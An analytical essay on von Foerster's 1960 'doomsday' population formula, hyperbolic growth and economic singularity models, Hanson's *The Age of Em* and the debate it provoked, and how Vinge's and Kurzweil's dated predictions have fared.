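Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Heinz von Foerster, who studied feedback and control at the University of Illinois, and his two co-authors thought that people might be an exception because they can communicate. If people form coalitions, the population becomes something like a single player in a game against nature, and it may play better as it grows. The three researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people.

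They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains. Starting from 1960, the population doubles by 1993, again by 2010 and again by 2018.

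The calculated date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so naming a day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula with what happened. The years in which the population reached 3, 4, 5 and 6 billion come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the two later figures are United Nations estimates.

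| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth since the row above, formula | Yearly growth since the row above, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 | Infinite | 0.8% |

### When and why it failed

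Accounts differ on when the formula failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence was evident from the late 1970s, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it at around 1993. The growth columns explain the difference. In the 1960s the population grew faster than the formula predicted and built up a lead. Its growth fell behind the formula's in the mid-1970s, but the lead took almost twenty years to disappear, so the failure was not visible in the total for most of that time.

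The formula had an excellent record until then. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports on an essay in Science by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the curve consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. A forecaster choosing a method by its track record in 1985 would have picked this formula just before it began to fail.

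Von Foerster and his colleagues were right about food. They argued that technology had always kept up with population and would do so for at least three more generations, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". But better living conditions stopped leading to more surviving children. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily. Birchenall argues that von Foerster's group mistook passing conditions for permanent ones. He points out that an observer in 200 BCE who made the same mistake and extended the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

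It is unclear how seriously von Foerster and his colleagues meant the paper. Rocha, who discussed it with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek, partly meant to show how hopeless it is to extrapolate a system that can regulate itself. The paper supports this reading. It runs the formula backwards and calculates that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. It also proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold the population steady, and calculates that this would have to cut the birth rate by about half. However, when readers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous", von Foerster and his colleagues defended the mathematics with some spirit.

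The paper's subtitle predicts a near-infinite population in 2026 if the growth of the past two thousand years continues. That pattern of growth didn't continue, so the conditional statement remains true, but anyone who treated it as a forecast of 2026 was wrong.

### How growth reaches infinity on a date

Suppose that a quantity x grows according to

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b),

with a and b both positive. Its proportional growth rate is a·x^b, which increases as x does. Dividing both sides by x^(1+b) and integrating from a starting value x₀ gives

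x^(−b) = x₀^(−b) − a·b·t.

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at

t* = x₀^(−b) / (a·b).

Since x^(−b) can approach zero only if x grows without limit, x becomes infinite at t*. If b is zero, the solution is instead the exponential x = x₀·e^(at), which can be very large but is finite at every date. Kurzweil's pace of progress doubles each decade, so its growth is exponential.

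The date can also be written more simply as t* = 1/(b·g), where g is the initial growth rate. A population that starts at 2 percent a year reaches infinity after 50 years if b is 1, after 500 years if b is 0.1 and after 5,000 if b is 0.01. Johansen and Sornette stress that any positive power, however small, is enough. But with b at 0.01, the growth rate would rise only from 2 to 2.5 percent in the first thousand years. No one could distinguish that from an exponential using historical data, so whether a formula ever reaches infinity can depend on a difference too small to measure.

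Von Foerster's fit isn't a borderline case like this, because his b is about 1.01.

### A date that moves

If the population followed a hyperbola, later data should have narrowed the date. Johansen and Sornette used United Nations figures up to 1998 and got 2078 from a simple fit. After adding oscillations around the curve, they settled on 2052, plus or minus ten years. *Hominid evolution* (2010) gave about 2040. Yakovenko, with data up to 2023, got 2030.

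The original margin of 5.5 years depended on the formula having the right shape. Johansen and Sornette explain that so many dates are possible because quite different combinations of date and exponent fit the noisy data almost equally well. A later date with a steeper curve can pass through much the same points as an earlier date with a gentler one.

Yakovenko checks the shape by plotting 1/N, where N is the population. If N follows a simple hyperbola, 1/N falls in a straight line that reaches zero on the date of the singularity. He finds such a line only between about 1700 and 2000. Before 1700, 1/N fell about a quarter as steeply, and since 2000 the points have bent away from zero. The law therefore held for about three hundred years, not the two thousand that von Foerster and his colleagues thought. Yakovenko attributes its beginning to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

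He then replaces the infinity with a rounded peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The fall comes entirely from his choice of a curve that is symmetrical about 2030, so data from the rising side can't test it. The population would have to shrink by about 1.1 percent a year for 32 years, faster than the 0.77 percent Nautilus gives for Japan today. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News' *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026). The UN's estimate for 2026 is already above Yakovenko's maximum, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.

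### The same curve in economics

Economists have a mechanism that could produce such a curve. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) assumed that each person has some chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the invention, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. If better technology leads to more food, and more food to more people, the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, as in the formula above with b equal to 1.

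Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that, until the twentieth century, growth was faster when there were more people. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, the largest, had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On Flinders Island, the smallest, the people had died out. He had predicted this order, but five regions are a small sample, and size was not the only difference between them, since Eurasia also had most of the animals that people could domesticate.

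His model allows for the acceleration to end, because people have fewer children once they become rich enough. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as the cancellation of the singularity. New ideas still made people richer, but the extra wealth no longer led to a larger population that could have more ideas. He suggests that AI could restore that link by turning money into researchers, so the failed population forecast still matters to the debate about superintelligence.

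Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew more than a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. In this model, growth stays at one rate for a long time and then jumps, rather than accelerating towards a date. After another jump of that size, world output might double in days or weeks. Hanson called this only a weak suggestion, rightly, since he had just two earlier jumps to go on. But his model fits the break that Yakovenko finds around 1700, and the lack of any acceleration in recent decades, better than a single hyperbola does.

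David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) adds random shocks to the hyperbolic model of growth. Roodman used world output since 10,000 BCE to estimate how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. In the fitted model, output almost inevitably explodes to infinity, with 2047 as the median year, although recent growth had been slower than the model predicted. Roodman did not conclude that output would become infinite. When he added natural resources that production could use up, the explosion could turn into a collapse, and he took this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it looks.

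These economic fits are less independent of the population curve than they seem. Nobody measured world output in the year 1000, so estimates for such dates are largely a population figure multiplied by a guess at income per head. Because those guesses vary little before about 1800, a hyperbola in early output mostly reproduces von Foerster's population hyperbola.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of the mechanism instead of fitting a long curve. He asked whether computing can replace other inputs and other purchases. If computing makes up 2 percent of an economy and grows by 30 percent a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent, the whole economy grows by about 2.6 percent. If computing's share rises to half, growth reaches 16 percent. If computing becomes so cheap that its share falls to half a percent, growth drops to 2.1 percent,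 even though computing still grows by 30 percent a year.

Nordhaus tested for such shifts, mostly in American data. Some measures, such as the share of income going to owners of capital, were moving in the direction the theory requires, but slowly, and others were not. He concluded that a singularity was not near. His data come from before the spread of language models, so they don't reflect the effects of those models. But his tests are easy to repeat, and they don't rely on extrapolating from two thousand years of rough estimates.

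### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad uses von Foerster's curve as a warning. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect the growth that would have to follow. Exponential growth of 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold gain, so many advocates assume hyperbolic growth instead. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and reaches infinity about three days later, at 18 months.

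Thorstad argues that such claims need unusually strong evidence and that the evidence is against them, because good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because research spending rose enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

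The chip figures can also support the other side. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes chips about three million times more powerful. Research effort rose 18-fold to keep that growth steady, which is slightly less than the fifth root of three million. If machines did the research, and effective effort rose in direct proportion to chip power, the growth rate would be roughly proportional to chip power raised to the exponent 0.8, as in the blow-up equation with b equal to 0.8.

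Thorstad says that falling research productivity describes what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research machines could supply, so the disagreement is about supply. Research takes experiments, factories and electricity as well as thinking, and if those other inputs grow slowly, a millionfold increase in thinking may raise effective research effort by much less. The exponent also comes from only 43 years of data on a single industry, and von Foerster and his colleagues made their mistake even with two thousand years of data.

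Defining x is also a problem, because intelligence, unlike population, has no agreed unit. Thorstad mentions the claim that machine intelligence grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, which is what doubling every two years gives, and asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for that to be true. Growth may be exponential when measured in calculations per second. But if each doubling of speed adds the same number of rating points, the same machines improve linearly when measured by rating. The share of chess games they win against people has already stopped rising.

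The population case is a less reliable guide to when such growth would stop. Human population growth stopped accelerating because parents chose smaller families. Machines have no equivalent choice, although their owners might decide to build fewer. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports that Birchenall recommends the same caution about AI, whose present progress can be real without inevitably leading to ever faster growth. That is a fair reason to doubt the extrapolation, but it doesn't imply an early slowdown.

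### What an infinity in a formula shows

No population can be infinite, so a formula that predicts an infinite one must fail before the date it names. How long before depends on facts the formula leaves out, such as the amount of land and how fast people can have children. About eleven hours before that date, von Foerster's curve puts one person on every square metre of land. Birth rates set an earlier limit. Even if half of all people were women who each had one child every year, and nobody died, the population would grow by only 50 percent a year, and the curve requires faster growth than that from late 2024. These limits give only the latest dates at which the curve could fail, and the population actually departed from it in the 1970s, half a century before the singularity.

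A better derivation can still lead to infinity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) starts from a model in which cooperation multiplies the growth rate by e^(Ky), where y is the population and K is a positive constant. It obtains the hyperbola by approximating this factor as 1 + Ky, which is accurate only while Ky is small. Near the singularity, Ky is large and the approximation is far too low. At Ky = 3, for example, it gives 4 when the true value is about 20. The full model therefore grows faster and would reach infinity even sooner. A realistic answer requires a different assumption about cooperation.

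Hyperbolic models also have a calculable prediction horizon, beyond which their forecasts are too imprecise to be useful. If von Foerster's date moves by his own margin of 5.5 years in either direction and the other constants stay fixed, the forecast for 1990 ranges from 4.4 to 5.9 billion people, which is still useful, but the forecast for 2020 ranges from 15 to 131 billion. (In a proper fit the constants would shift together and narrow these ranges somewhat.) The forecasts lose precision because of the shape of the curve, not because of minds cleverer than ours, and they do so years before the singularity. The actual figure for 2020, 7.9 billion, is below the forecast range, so the model's horizon had no bearing on real population growth.

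Some authors still think the infinity is informative. Johansen and Sornette write that singularities never occur in reality but foreshadow a change of regime. They suggested in 2001 that the transition had already begun, because population growth had peaked around 1970. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) goes further, arguing that the growth spiral that began around 1700 started a terminal phase of human existence. The argument assumes that humanity had to pass six hard steps to get there, and a different assumption could change the result.

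Johansen and Sornette are partly right. If growth has closely followed a hyperbola and the date is near, a forecaster can rule out growth continuing on that curve. This was useful in 1960 because it meant that a growth rate that had been rising for centuries would have to stop rising within a lifetime. But a forecaster couldn't use the formula to work out what would stop it. Growth slows if more people die or if fewer are born, and the 24 estimates fitted a future of famine or war and one of smaller families equally well. To choose between them, she would have had to study contraception, schooling and what parents wanted.

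## Hanson's forecast of a society of copied minds

Hanson argued in 1998 that our view of the future fades into fog rather than ending at a wall. He later tried to show how much a forecaster could still make out. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world run by brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. The book covers their wages, cities, marriages, laws and swearing, in a society where copies of one worker can fill a million jobs at once.

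### Ordinary tools for a strange world

Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to scan a brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the full model on cheap parallel computers. They wouldn't have to understand how the brain thinks. In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares this to moving an old program to a new computer by writing an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one. The emulated person, or "em", would remember being the person in the scanner, and someone would have to persuade it that it was now the emulation.

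He also assumes that ems arrive while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He treats ems as black boxes. Their owners can run, pause, copy, erase, speed up or slow down an em, but they can't redesign it beyond a limited set of tweaks. Hanson then applies the standard results of one academic field after another, moving on when a question gets hard. He describes the new era after people have got used to it, because he thinks behaviour during a transition is harder to predict.

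These assumptions preserve much of individuality. Ems stay separate from one another, and their abilities stay within or near the human range. The book discusses merged minds only briefly, as a variation. Hanson drops the rule that each mind has at most one continuation, and he deliberately ignores whether a copy is the same person. He also stops short of Vinge's wall, since an em that thinks a thousand times faster than we do is only weakly superhuman. So the book is a good test of whether forecasting still works when minds can be copied, but a poor test for minds that are qualitatively better than ours.

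### Births, deaths and copies

Human populations grow slowly because a couple can raise only so many children, and a child takes about twenty years to become a trained worker. An em can be duplicated by copying a large file, and the copy has every skill of the original. The number of ems can therefore grow as fast as factories can build hardware to run them.

A census of ems (brain emulations) would have to record each new copy and each ending, and it would need a rule about what to leave out. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. Counting each archive as a person would add about 105,000 people per em per subjective year, so a useful census would count only the minds that are running.

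The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so the number of ems that a given amount of hardware can run depends on how fast they think. Hardware that runs a million ems at human speed could instead run a billion at a thousandth of that speed, or a thousand at a thousand times that speed. In each case, the ems together experience a million years per calendar year. Hanson calls the fast ones "kilo-ems" and considers their speed typical.

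### Why copying pushes wages down

Suppose a million ems work as accountants for $50 an hour, and the hardware and energy to run each one cost $2 an hour. The wage halves each time the number of accountants quadruples. Factories can double the hardware every month. As long as the wage is above $2, someone can profit by filling the new machines with copies.

| Months | Accountants (millions) | Hourly wage | Gain from one more copy, per hour |
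|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $50.00 | $48.00 |
| 2 | 4 | $25.00 | $23.00 |
| 4 | 16 | $12.50 | $10.50 |
| 6 | 64 | $6.25 | $4.25 |
| 8 | 256 | $3.13 | $1.13 |
| 9.3 | 625 | $2.00 | None |

If the number of accountants grew by 1 percent a year, as a human population might, the same fall in wages would take almost 650 years. Higher demand would only delay the fall. If employers wanted four times as many accountants at every wage, the wage would reach $2 two months later.

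The argument depends on competition as well as copying. If all the accountants were copies of one woman and acted together, they would stop copying when the wage reached $4, because their combined profit is greatest there. Rivals would have a reason to keep copying. Hanson therefore expects wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 competing humans and found 1,000 useful tweaks. In the example, that means a wage of $8 or less, which the accountants reach in a little over five months. He accepts that strong global regulation of copying could prevent this, but thinks it would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

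Whether copying makes anyone poorer depends on whether income is measured per copy or across all of a person's copies. If one person's copies always hold a tenth of these jobs, each copy's wage drops by 96 percent while their combined income rises from $5 million an hour to $125 million. By the end, they spend all of it on hardware. An economist can forecast both the wage and the combined income without deciding which one is the person's income.

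Hanson thinks this kind of poverty need not involve hunger, grime or pain, because a beautiful virtual office costs very little extra to run. Ems would still work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day.

### An economy that doubles every month

Fast minds contribute less to Hanson's growth forecast than one might expect. He thinks growth today is slow because factories can make machines quickly but can't make workers. In a standard model where machines earn a third of all income, doubling the machines alone raises output by 26 percent, while doubling both machines and workers raises it by 100 percent.

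Hanson estimates in two ways how fast an economy of copied minds would double. The first estimate starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times longer, in about five weeks. The second estimate assumes another jump in growth like those that came with farming and industry. In his talk, the economy doubles every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump as large as either of these would reduce the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. In his book, this second estimate is one week to one month, and Hanson uses a month as his working figure.

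At that rate, output grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib (2016). He expected zoning laws, scarce resources and jobs that ems do badly to slow growth, and said he would be amazed if an em economy even doubled today's growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that people could have used bottlenecks to argue against the rise of farming or industry, and that his book is about what happens once someone overcomes them. The earlier jumps show that obstacles can be overcome, but not that every obstacle to growth 180 times faster than today's will be. A single essential input that takes a year to expand would hold back the rest.

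The same growth would look slow to a kilo-em. She experiences a calendar month as about 83 years, so she would see the economy grow by less than 1 percent in each year she experiences.

### Clans and spurs

Hanson calls the copies of one original human a clan. He expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages, each under a single name such as "John". An em could watch older copies of herself in the same job to see how her career would go, and could choose a husband knowing how other copies' marriages to his clan had turned out. Where the individual no longer works as a unit, Hanson bases his forecast on another. He expects clans, more than individual ems, to borrow money, bear legal liability and bargain over wages. He thinks "one em, one vote" would work badly, but votes weighted by speed might be feasible.

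Short-lived copies, or "spurs", do most of the work. An em might make several at the start of the day, each to do one task and then end or retire. An em who works 12 hours in 24 uses two hours of hardware time for every hour of work, while a spur, which starts out rested, uses only one. Hanson estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, but whatever the spur learns is lost.

In his talk, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers twenty years of two-hour working days. Each morning there were a thousand copies of him, each with a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. A register that counted every copy as a new person would record 999 deaths a day and a life expectancy of about two hours, even though the plumber would describe his life as one of leisure.

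Hanson expects spurs to see things the plumber's way. He compares a spur to someone at a party who has taken a drug that will erase her memory of the evening. She could think that she is about to die, or that she is the same person as ever and just won't remember tonight. Hanson predicts that ems will take the second attitude, whether or not it is philosophically correct, because those who do will get along better in a competitive world.

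Selection of this kind could be very powerful, since a copy inherits all of its original's attitudes. But employers select spurs for their behavior, and a spur that dreads its ending but works well is as profitable as a contented one. Competition therefore gives more reason to expect that spurs will cooperate than that they won't mind ending.

### The people who own everything

Ordinary humans would lose their jobs but would start out owning all the capital. If investments grew with the economy, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. But Hanson says that people with no savings, insurance or family to rely on would starve.

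Hanson hopes ems would leave human owners alone, much as workers today don't kill pensioners for their money, because both groups rely on the same laws and banks. Caplan answered that ems live through millennia in one human year. He estimated that if each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year is around 40 percent. That figure assumes about a hundred generations per human year. At Hanson's typical em speed there would be about forty, each lasting 25 years, and the chance would be 18 percent, which is still a substantial risk. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope and no guarantee.

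### Whether ems come first

Hanson's weakest assumption, in hindsight, is that ems will arrive well before other human-level AI. He used to ask researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. Language models now write, program and, as with the Erdős problem, produce new proofs, while nobody has emulated a human brain.

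Some readers doubted Hanson's forecast at the time too. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) questioned whether human-level intelligence is too complex for people to understand before they can emulate it. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander argued that engineers usually invent their own solution before they can copy nature's, as when they built cars without imitating muscles. Programs could already beat chess grandmasters while researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with only a few neurons.

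Hanson's best answer is that ems could matter even if they came second. In his blog post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he points out that old technologies with many different uses often survive alongside new ones, as wood has alongside steel. Human brains compete badly with software partly because they run on slow biological hardware. Ems would run on the same hardware as their rivals and might win back jobs that humans had lost. He thinks his scenario would still be fairly relevant if ems earned only 10 percent of world income.

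But cheap software can price ems out of work. An accountant em who costs $2 an hour to run can't survive on less, so she loses any job that a program does equally well for 50 cents an hour. Hanson's forecast therefore requires emulated brains to stay cheaper than software for some large group of tasks. The post was written before ChatGPT and uses Windows 10 as its example of a current program.

The post also shows how hard the odds on a conditional forecast can be to interpret. In the book, Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of futures in which his key assumptions hold, and at least 5 percent of all futures. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the assumptions have about a one in six chance of holding. In the post, he raised the second figure to 80 percent. But the claim he offered to bet on applies only once ems are as cheap as the median worker,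 so it still assumes that ems arrive, and he left blank both the share of income they must earn and the deadline. Hanson was still presenting the scenario a decade after the book, in *The Age of EM* (2026), a talk for the Foresight Institute.

### Docile ems and inhuman ones

Caplan's main objection was that even if ems arrive, humans would at first decide whose brains to copy, and would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Since most people wouldn't regard ems as human, the law would let owners enslave them and threaten them with pain, just as Stalin had motivated his nuclear scientists with fear of execution. If so, Caplan thought, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details were wrong.

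Hanson replied that the world's most productive people are nothing like robots, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would expect decent treatment as ems, or someone would have to kill them against their will. The book also argues that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery. In the accountants' case, an owner who pays nothing gains $48 an hour at the start and at most $6 once the wage is within Hanson's factor of four.

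That is a good reason to expect less slavery, though some owners might still want the $6. Hanson's evidence about productivity also comes mostly from people who were free to leave their jobs, so it may not apply well to workers whom an owner can restart from a recent backup.

Caplan then audited a sample of the book. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on his blog Bet On It, he used a random number generator to pick five pages from three of the book's six parts, and he judged the book 80 percent wrong. Hanson went through the 23 quotations Caplan had chosen and reported in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he had set aside four as misreadings or non-judgements. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63 percent. Six of those disagreements came from his belief that ems would be robot-like, and without them he would have rejected just under a third of the 19.

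Alexander thought competition would favour ems whom engineers had "lobotomized and drugged" until they no longer fell in love or wanted a holiday, a stranger outcome than docility. These ems would be parts of what he calls the Ascended Economy, a system of production that no longer needs people. He suspected that Hanson had kept his ems human because readers want characters they can relate to, the same reason *Star Wars* has human pilots.

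In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that human traits evolved because they were useful, so repurposing them makes more sense than discarding them. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind can notice hidden problems, and love helps people form lasting relationships. He gave Alexander, a psychiatrist who also wrote long essays, as an example of the kind of person worth copying unchanged in an em economy.

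This may hold for the first ems, but under Hanson's own economics even a small improvement is valuable. If one clan found a tweak that cut its hardware cost from $2.00 to $1.80 without harming its work, it could underbid every other clan. Hanson assumes that brains are too complex for much redesign. But the em era lasts a year or two, which gives kilo-em researchers one or two thousand years of their own time to study the problem. They would also have copies of the world's best minds and as many test subjects as they could afford. It is hard to be confident that they would find nothing important.

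### Hundreds of forecasts

In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asked people to assume the book's scenario came true, then judge the book by how many forecasts it made and how accurate they were by the standards of academic theory. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that he would rank the book at about the 20th percentile of social scientists' work for accuracy and the 99th or higher for number of forecasts.

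A large number of forecasts can make a scenario seem better supported than it is. If a hundred independent claims each have an 80 percent chance of being right, about 80 will be right, and rarely fewer than 70. If they all depend on a single premise with an 80 percent chance of being right, the average is still 80, but either all of them are right or none are. Caplan's audit suggests that Hanson's forecasts partly depend on a shared premise in this way, since one premise about motivation decided six of the 19 claims. Agreement with standard theory is also a weaker test than it sounds, because economists developed that theory by studying people who can't copy themselves.

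Hanson argued that the book was worth writing even if its scenario was unlikely. He told John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that if it is worth writing a hundred books of scenarios about the future, then any scenario with at least a 1 percent chance is worth one of them. That is a sensible way to divide up research, but someone planning a pension would also need the other scenarios and some idea of how likely each one is.

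Hanson's detailed forecast covers only the first year or two after the first cheap em, a small part of a 40-year plan. He then expects another change, to "I know not what". He also finds the fate of ordinary humans harder to predict than that of ems. He told one audience to worry less about whether ems will let humans retire in peace than about what follows the age of em.

Some of Hanson's reasoning could hold without ems. His argument about wages requires only capable workers that factories can mass-produce, and in his talk he applies it to robots in general. It also doesn't depend on which copy of an accountant is the real one. Hours of work, hardware costs and total output have definite values even when a thousand workers remember the same childhood, so a conditional forecast can be coherent without unique persons. The forecast could still be wrong if its assumptions hold, because ems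 might arrive first and compete fiercely, as Hanson assumes, and their spurs might still panic at the end of every shift.

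## How the dated predictions of Vinge and Kurzweil have fared

Vinge and Kurzweil put dates on their predictions, and as of October 2026 many of those dates have passed. Those predictions can now be checked, whereas nobody can score Hanson's forecasts until someone builds an em.

### Vinge's window

In his 1993 essay, Vinge cites Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid a deadline that slid forward in the same way, Vinge gave fixed years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also quotes Good, who had thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

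As Vinge expected, greater-than-human intelligence did not arrive before 2005. By 2026 machines outdo most people at programming and some kinds of mathematics, but no system clearly surpasses the best human minds across nearly all intellectual work, so it is too early to judge his later date of 2030.

A window this wide is hard to test before it closes. Suppose "surprised" meant a 5 percent chance of arrival before 2005 and a 5 percent chance after 2030, with the other 90 percent spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. About four and a quarter of those years remain, and they account for roughly 15 percent of the original probability. Someone who had learned nothing since 1993 except that superhuman intelligence hadn't arrived would now give it a 75 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The chance of a later arrival would have risen from 5 percent to 25 percent, but the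 forecast hasn't failed.

Vinge also wrote that if the Singularity were never going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers couldn't automate the design of ever more complex machines. The speed of individual processors did level off at about that time. But computers gained power by running many processors at once, and Kurzweil's 2024 figures show that the price of computing kept falling steeply, so by that measure the leveling off Vinge described did not happen.

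Vinge was less successful in judging the routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought that amplifying human intelligence, through networks and better links between people and computers, was very likely a much easier route than AI alone. So far AI has gone much further, although the leading models learned from text that networked people wrote.

### Six claims from one chapter

Kurzweil made more claims, and more specific ones. In *The Six Epochs* he expected supercomputers to have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by the end of the decade, which he estimated would take 10^16 to 10^19 calculations per second. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reports that IBM's planned Sequoia machine, at 2 × 10^16, would be nearly eight times faster than the fastest supercomputer then running. The fastest existing machine therefore ran at about 2.5 × 10^15, a quarter of his low figure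 and one four-thousandth of his high one. Sequoia was due in 2012, so he missed the low figure by only a year or two.

He expected computers of personal size to reach the same level by 2020. One of the fastest graphics cards for home computers that year performed about 4 × 10^13 calculations per second, some 250 times too few even for the low figure. At the rate of improvement he now reports, one doubling every 16 months, that is more than ten years behind. (The same card could do less precise arithmetic faster, which narrows the gap.)

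The claim about drugs came from a 2003 conference. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had said that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that such drugs would be available in five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved the effect in mice by blocking a gene in fat cells. No such drug existed in 2013. Semaglutide, which American regulators approved for weight loss in 2021, works mainly by making people want less food. Kurzweil had cited Watson as a scientist who failed to think exponentially, but Watson's prediction for 2053 could still prove right.

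Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that researchers would understand all of the brain's several hundred regions in detail within two decades, and they still don't. At the time, he said, they had impressive models of a couple of dozen regions. His prediction looks modest by his own standards, since going from 24 regions to 384 takes only four doublings, or one every five years. But the number of modelled regions was probably a poor measure of progress, because a model can reproduce some of what a region does without explaining the rest. In 2010 Kurzweil also cited the Blue Brain Project's plan to simulate the entire human neocortex by 2018, but no such simulation existed by then.

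Kurzweil also predicted that in the 2020s, nanotechnology would let manufacturing devices make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. The decade has just over three years left, and no device on sale or in a laboratory comes close to doing this.

The remaining claim is that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on it, with detailed rules for the test and the money going to the winner's chosen foundation. The rules matter because loose ones make the test easy. In a 2008 contest, a chatbot called Elbot convinced three of 12 judges that it was human. One more would have taken it past the contest's 30 percent threshold, though hardly anyone would have said Elbot had human-level intelligence. Today's language models are far better at conversation, and this claim is the most likely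 of those still open to come true.

| Claim | Due | Position in October 2026 | Where the claim appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Didn't happen | Quoted by Vinge |
| Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Not before 2005; otherwise open | Vinge |
| Brain-scale supercomputer | 2010 | A year or two late on the low estimate | *The Six Epochs* |
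| Drug for eating freely without gaining weight | 2008–2013 | Wrong | *The Six Epochs* |
| Brain-scale personal computer | 2020 | Wrong, probably by about a decade | *The Six Epochs* |
| Detailed understanding of every brain region | 2025 | Wrong | *The Six Epochs* |
| Nanotechnology that makes almost any product | 2020s | Open, but very unlikely | *The Six Epochs* |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open, with good prospects | *The Six Epochs* |

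### Kurzweil marks his own work

Kurzweil complains, fairly, about a critic who listed eight of his predictions for 2009, called five of them false and ignored the rest of his predictions. Eight are too few to judge a forecaster by, and the choice of which to examine can decide the verdict. Kurzweil reviewed all 147 that he counted in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent success rate he claims. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, which calls the scoring of his record difficult and contentious, reports that in an earlier count he had found 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 percent in all.

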